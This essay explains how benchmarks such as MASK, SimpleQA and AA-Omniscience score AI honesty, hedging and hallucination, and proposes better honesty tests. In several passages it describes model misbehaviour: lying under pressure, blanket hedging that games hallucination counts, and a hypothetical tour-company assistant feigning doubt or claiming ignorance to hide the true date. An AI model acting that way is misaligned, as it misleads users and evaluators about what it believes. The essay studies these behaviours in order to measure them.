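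The main honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so an example where the model evades or has no belief counts as much as an honest answer. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13% of examples and was explicitly honest in only 14%, so it scored 0.87. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest in 48% but lied in 27%, so it scored 0.73.

In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers defends not counting evasive replies as lies, because a model that always evades has told no explicit lies. The developer acknowledges that lies of omission then count as evasion, even though they also manipulate what the user believes. The score is therefore best read as a measure of how often models lie outright, not of how candid they are.

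### How factual benchmarks grade a hedge

SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and hedging an answer does not change its grade. According to *Introducing SimpleQA* (OpenAI, 2024), an answer that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". The grading instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also accept a right answer followed by "but I'm not sure and would have to double check".

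*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the questions and the grading instructions. If a reply mentions several candidates and settles on one, the grader judges that one. If it settles on none, as in "either 1931 or 1934, I'm not sure which", the grader marks it as not attempted. This stops a model from getting credit by listing guesses, but if 1931 is wrong, "Probably 1931" is still marked wrong. The "Hedged" column in the results table contains only the share of questions not attempted, so Claude Opus 4's 64.5% doesn't measure how often it used words like "probably".

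These benchmarks do affect whether a model should answer at all. SimpleQA's summary score, the F-score, is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the questions attempted and the total number of questions. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of being right to the numerator, so guessing raises the score whenever that chance exceeds half the current F-score. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues give. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with an F-score of 55.6%, so it would have gained by guessing whenever its confidence was above about 28%.

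Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that deducts *p* points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.5 for a one-point penalty and 0.9 for a nine-point penalty.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-point penalty for each incorrect answer to 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law and health. Its main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models first tested.

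They also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer fully correctly. In their 2025 paper, GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

These figures measure how readily models guess instead of declining to answer. They don't measure whether the guesses sounded too sure, because the prompt allows only an answer without explanation or a clear statement that the model doesn't know. A model that follows the prompt can't write "probably". A low rate also doesn't show how many right answers a model withheld to achieve it.

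In Epoch AI's version of Google's *SimpleQA Verified* benchmark, the prompt describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. If a model then answers "1931", it would be unfair to score its wording as an overclaim, because it was told to guess.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' published rules distinguish between hedged and confident errors. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

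Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) states that Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and should generally avoid being deliberately vague.

OpenAI's ranking places "Probably 1931" below saying nothing, because the date is wrong. Under Anthropic's standard, the same answer is not a fault if the model's confidence is about 0.6 or 0.7. These rules don't conflict, because the first ranks results for the user and the second concerns honesty. But the ranking alone can't determine whether a model should hedge or decline, because the ranking depends on whether the answer is right, which is uncertain when the model responds. At a confidence of 0.6, the choice depends on how much better a hedged right answer is than no answer, and how much worse a hedged wrong one is.

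### Should only confident errors count as hallucinations?

Yona and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without an appropriate hedge. They would treat an appropriately hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

Their main argument is that abstaining sacrifices too many correct answers. In their simulation, a model answered 25% of all questions incorrectly. Withholding its least confident answers cut that to 5%, but also removed 52% of its correct answers. The model's confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated, so this loss came from the overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers.

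Out of every 100 questions, the model would originally have answered 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly. After the change, it answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines the other 59. About one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. Of the 59 it withholds, 39 (about 66%) would have been right. Hedging those 59 answers with "probably" would match their accuracy quite well, and the user would keep the 39 right answers.

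The share of right answers lost depends on discrimination, which was 0.71 in the simulation. Yona and colleagues calculate that about 28% would still be lost at a discrimination of 0.85, the upper end of the range they found in the literature. The share would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

One objection is that the new definition excuses error. A student who copies a wrong date from a chatbot into an essay is wrong even if the chatbot said "probably", and a developer could report no hallucinations by making its model hedge every answer. Yona and colleagues reply that users learn nothing from a uniform hedge, and that developers should keep making models more knowledgeable. This answers the objection only if someone checks that the hedges match the model's confidence. If evaluators only count unhedged errors, developers still have an incentive to make models hedge everything.

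Hallucination, as Yona and colleagues propose to define it, also differs from dishonesty. If a model wrongly gives 1931 in all 20 of its replies, an unhedged "1931" is faithful to its confidence, but they would still call it a hallucination. "There is a slight chance it was 1931" badly understates a confidence of 0.6, but a count of confident errors would ignore it. Counting confident errors is a reasonable way to measure one kind of harm to users, but it doesn't measure honesty.

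Another objection is that models may already represent the truth internally, so researchers should look for better probes instead of accepting hedged errors. Yona and colleagues support this research but doubt that any internal signal of truth covers all the obscure facts people ask about. They note that probes perform poorly on new kinds of statements, and they cite a study in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations but not to hallucinations.

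Their doubt is a conjecture, and newer models may prove it wrong. But a low hallucination rate wouldn't show this by itself, because a model could achieve one by getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or just by declining more often. To find out which, we would have to measure how many right answers it withholds. If discrimination did reach 0.95, declining would withhold few right answers, and the case for hedging errors would be weaker.

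Better probes would also improve honesty tests, because they could expose a model that answers "1931" every time while representing 1934 as the right year.

### Scoring the bridge answer

A graded score can distinguish "1931" from "Probably 1931". To use the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, the test converts the wording to a probability *r*. The penalty is the squared distance between *r* and the outcome, which is (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true and *r*² if it is false. The last column below shows the expected penalty for a speaker with a credence of 0.6.

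| Reply | Probability readers hear | Penalty if 1931 is right | Penalty if 1931 is wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "Probably 1931" | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| "Slightly better than even that it was 1931" | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| "There is a slight chance it was 1931" | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The expected penalty is lowest when readers hear exactly 0.6. It equals

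0.6 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.4 × *r*² = 0.24 + (*r* − 0.6)²

The 0.24 comes from the speaker's uncertainty about the date, and no choice of words can remove it. The other term, the squared gap between the probability the wording conveys and the speaker's credence, is the part that concerns honesty. It is 0.16 for both the flat answer and "a slight chance", but only 0.01 for "probably".

The penalties also reproduce OpenAI's ranking if "I don't know" counts as a probability of 0.5. The penalty is 0 for a confident right answer, 0.09 for a right answer with "probably", 0.25 for "I don't know", 0.49 for a wrong answer with "probably" and 1 for a confident wrong answer.

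The bridge opened in 1934, so if an evaluator looked only at this answer, "a slight chance" would easily score best, with a penalty of 0.04. Similarly, when a developer collects a model's errors and checks whether it hedged them, the model scores better the more doubt it expresses. Training on such a score would teach it to express doubt about everything. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring true and false claims together, because "a slight chance" receives a penalty of 0.64 when the date is right.

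### Keeping honesty apart from accuracy

Scoring all claims against the facts still doesn't isolate honesty. Suppose a model always gives the same answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions, but only 30% of those answers are right. Stating them flatly matches the model's confidence but gives an average Brier penalty of 0.70. A hedge that readers interpret as 30% confidence would reduce the penalty to 0.21. The hedge might help users, but it would misrepresent how strongly the model favours those answers.

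An evaluator can test honesty without knowing when the bridge opened by comparing the model's answer with its own further replies instead of the facts. Yona and colleagues interpret expressed confidence as an indication that the model would give the same answer again, so the hedge can be scored as a forecast of whether it will. If 12 of 20 new replies agree with 1931 and eight don't, the average penalty for "probably" is (12 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.49)/20 = 0.25. Subtracting the unavoidable 0.24 leaves 0.01.

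Twenty replies are too few to judge a single hedge this way. At a true confidence of 0.6, chance variation in the replies adds about 0.012 to the squared gap on average, which is more than the penalty for "probably". But an evaluator can estimate this added amount and subtract it from the average squared gap over many questions.

The test should report accuracy separately from honesty. A combined score would let a developer make up for overclaiming by teaching the model more facts. *The MASK Benchmark* found that models trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The second correlation partly reflects small models that had no consistent beliefs to contradict, and it was weaker but still negative when the researchers excluded those cases.

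An honesty score should also account for differences in how readers interpret the same hedge. The average squared gap between readers' interpretations and the model's confidence is the squared gap for their average interpretation plus the variance of their interpretations. In Kucharski's quiz, the median for "realistic possibility" was exactly 60%, but answers varied so much that its penalty at a confidence of 0.6 would be roughly 0.05. "Probable" would get about 0.03, even though its median was 75%, and "better than even" would get only about 0.003. These figures are rough because they treat each median as an average and assume the answers follow a bell curve.

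It would be harsh to call a single reply dishonest for a small gap between its wording and the model's confidence. An evaluator could call wording an overclaim only if the usual range of readings lies entirely above the model's confidence. "Probably 1931" would then barely pass if the model's confidence were 0.6 and fail if it were 0.3. The evaluator should not make this allowance when averaging over thousands of replies, because a small error that always goes in the same direction misleads many users.

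### Catching evasive hedges

A model might avoid blame for confident errors by hedging every answer. A test can detect this by including many questions that the model answers the same way every time. If its confidence is 1 and readers hear "probably" as 0.7, each needless "probably" adds a penalty of 0.09, the squared difference. The evaluator can also check whether the model's hedges score better than the best single hedge applied to all the same questions.

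Feigned doubt is harder to catch because it may appear only when the truth is unwelcome. Suppose a model consistently gives 1934 as the bridge's opening year when asked neutrally. But as an assistant for a tour company whose brochures give 1931, it tells a customer, "It's not clear when the bridge opened." MASK would probably record this as evasion. If the evaluator measured confidence by repeating the question in the tour company's setting, all 20 replies might express the same doubt, and the model would appear unsure.

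Combining MASK's method with a graded score would solve this problem. The evaluator would compare the model's confidence under neutral conditions with the confidence its wording conveys under pressure. In this example, the model's confidence in 1934, measured from its neutral replies, is 1, but its reply to the customer expresses serious doubt about 1934, so the gap is large.

The prompt must apply pressure without supplying evidence. If the tour company's prompt mentioned a newly discovered newspaper from 1931, the model might have good reason to become less sure. For this reason, MASK avoids prompts that claim new evidence. A useful control would change the brochures' date to 1934 and leave everything else the same. If the model's doubt disappeared when the truth suited the company, a poor grasp of hedging vocabulary could hardly explain the difference.

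Evaluators also need to separate refusals from claims of ignorance. If a model answers "1934" every time someone asks neutrally when the bridge opened, then "I don't know when it opened" misreports its confidence. A refusal such as "I can't discuss the bridge's history" may be unhelpful, but it doesn't misreport confidence. MASK puts both replies in the same category, and the usual faithfulness scores leave both out. An honesty test should count the refusal separately and score the false claim of ignorance as an underclaim.

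The size of the gap between stated and underlying confidence can't capture every difference in honesty. Whatever a reply's graded score, the test should flag it as a possible lie if it presents a date as likely when the model rejects that date in most of its neutral replies. "Probably 1931" would get a flag at a confidence of 0.2 but not at 0.6, where it would fail on accuracy and score almost perfectly on honesty.
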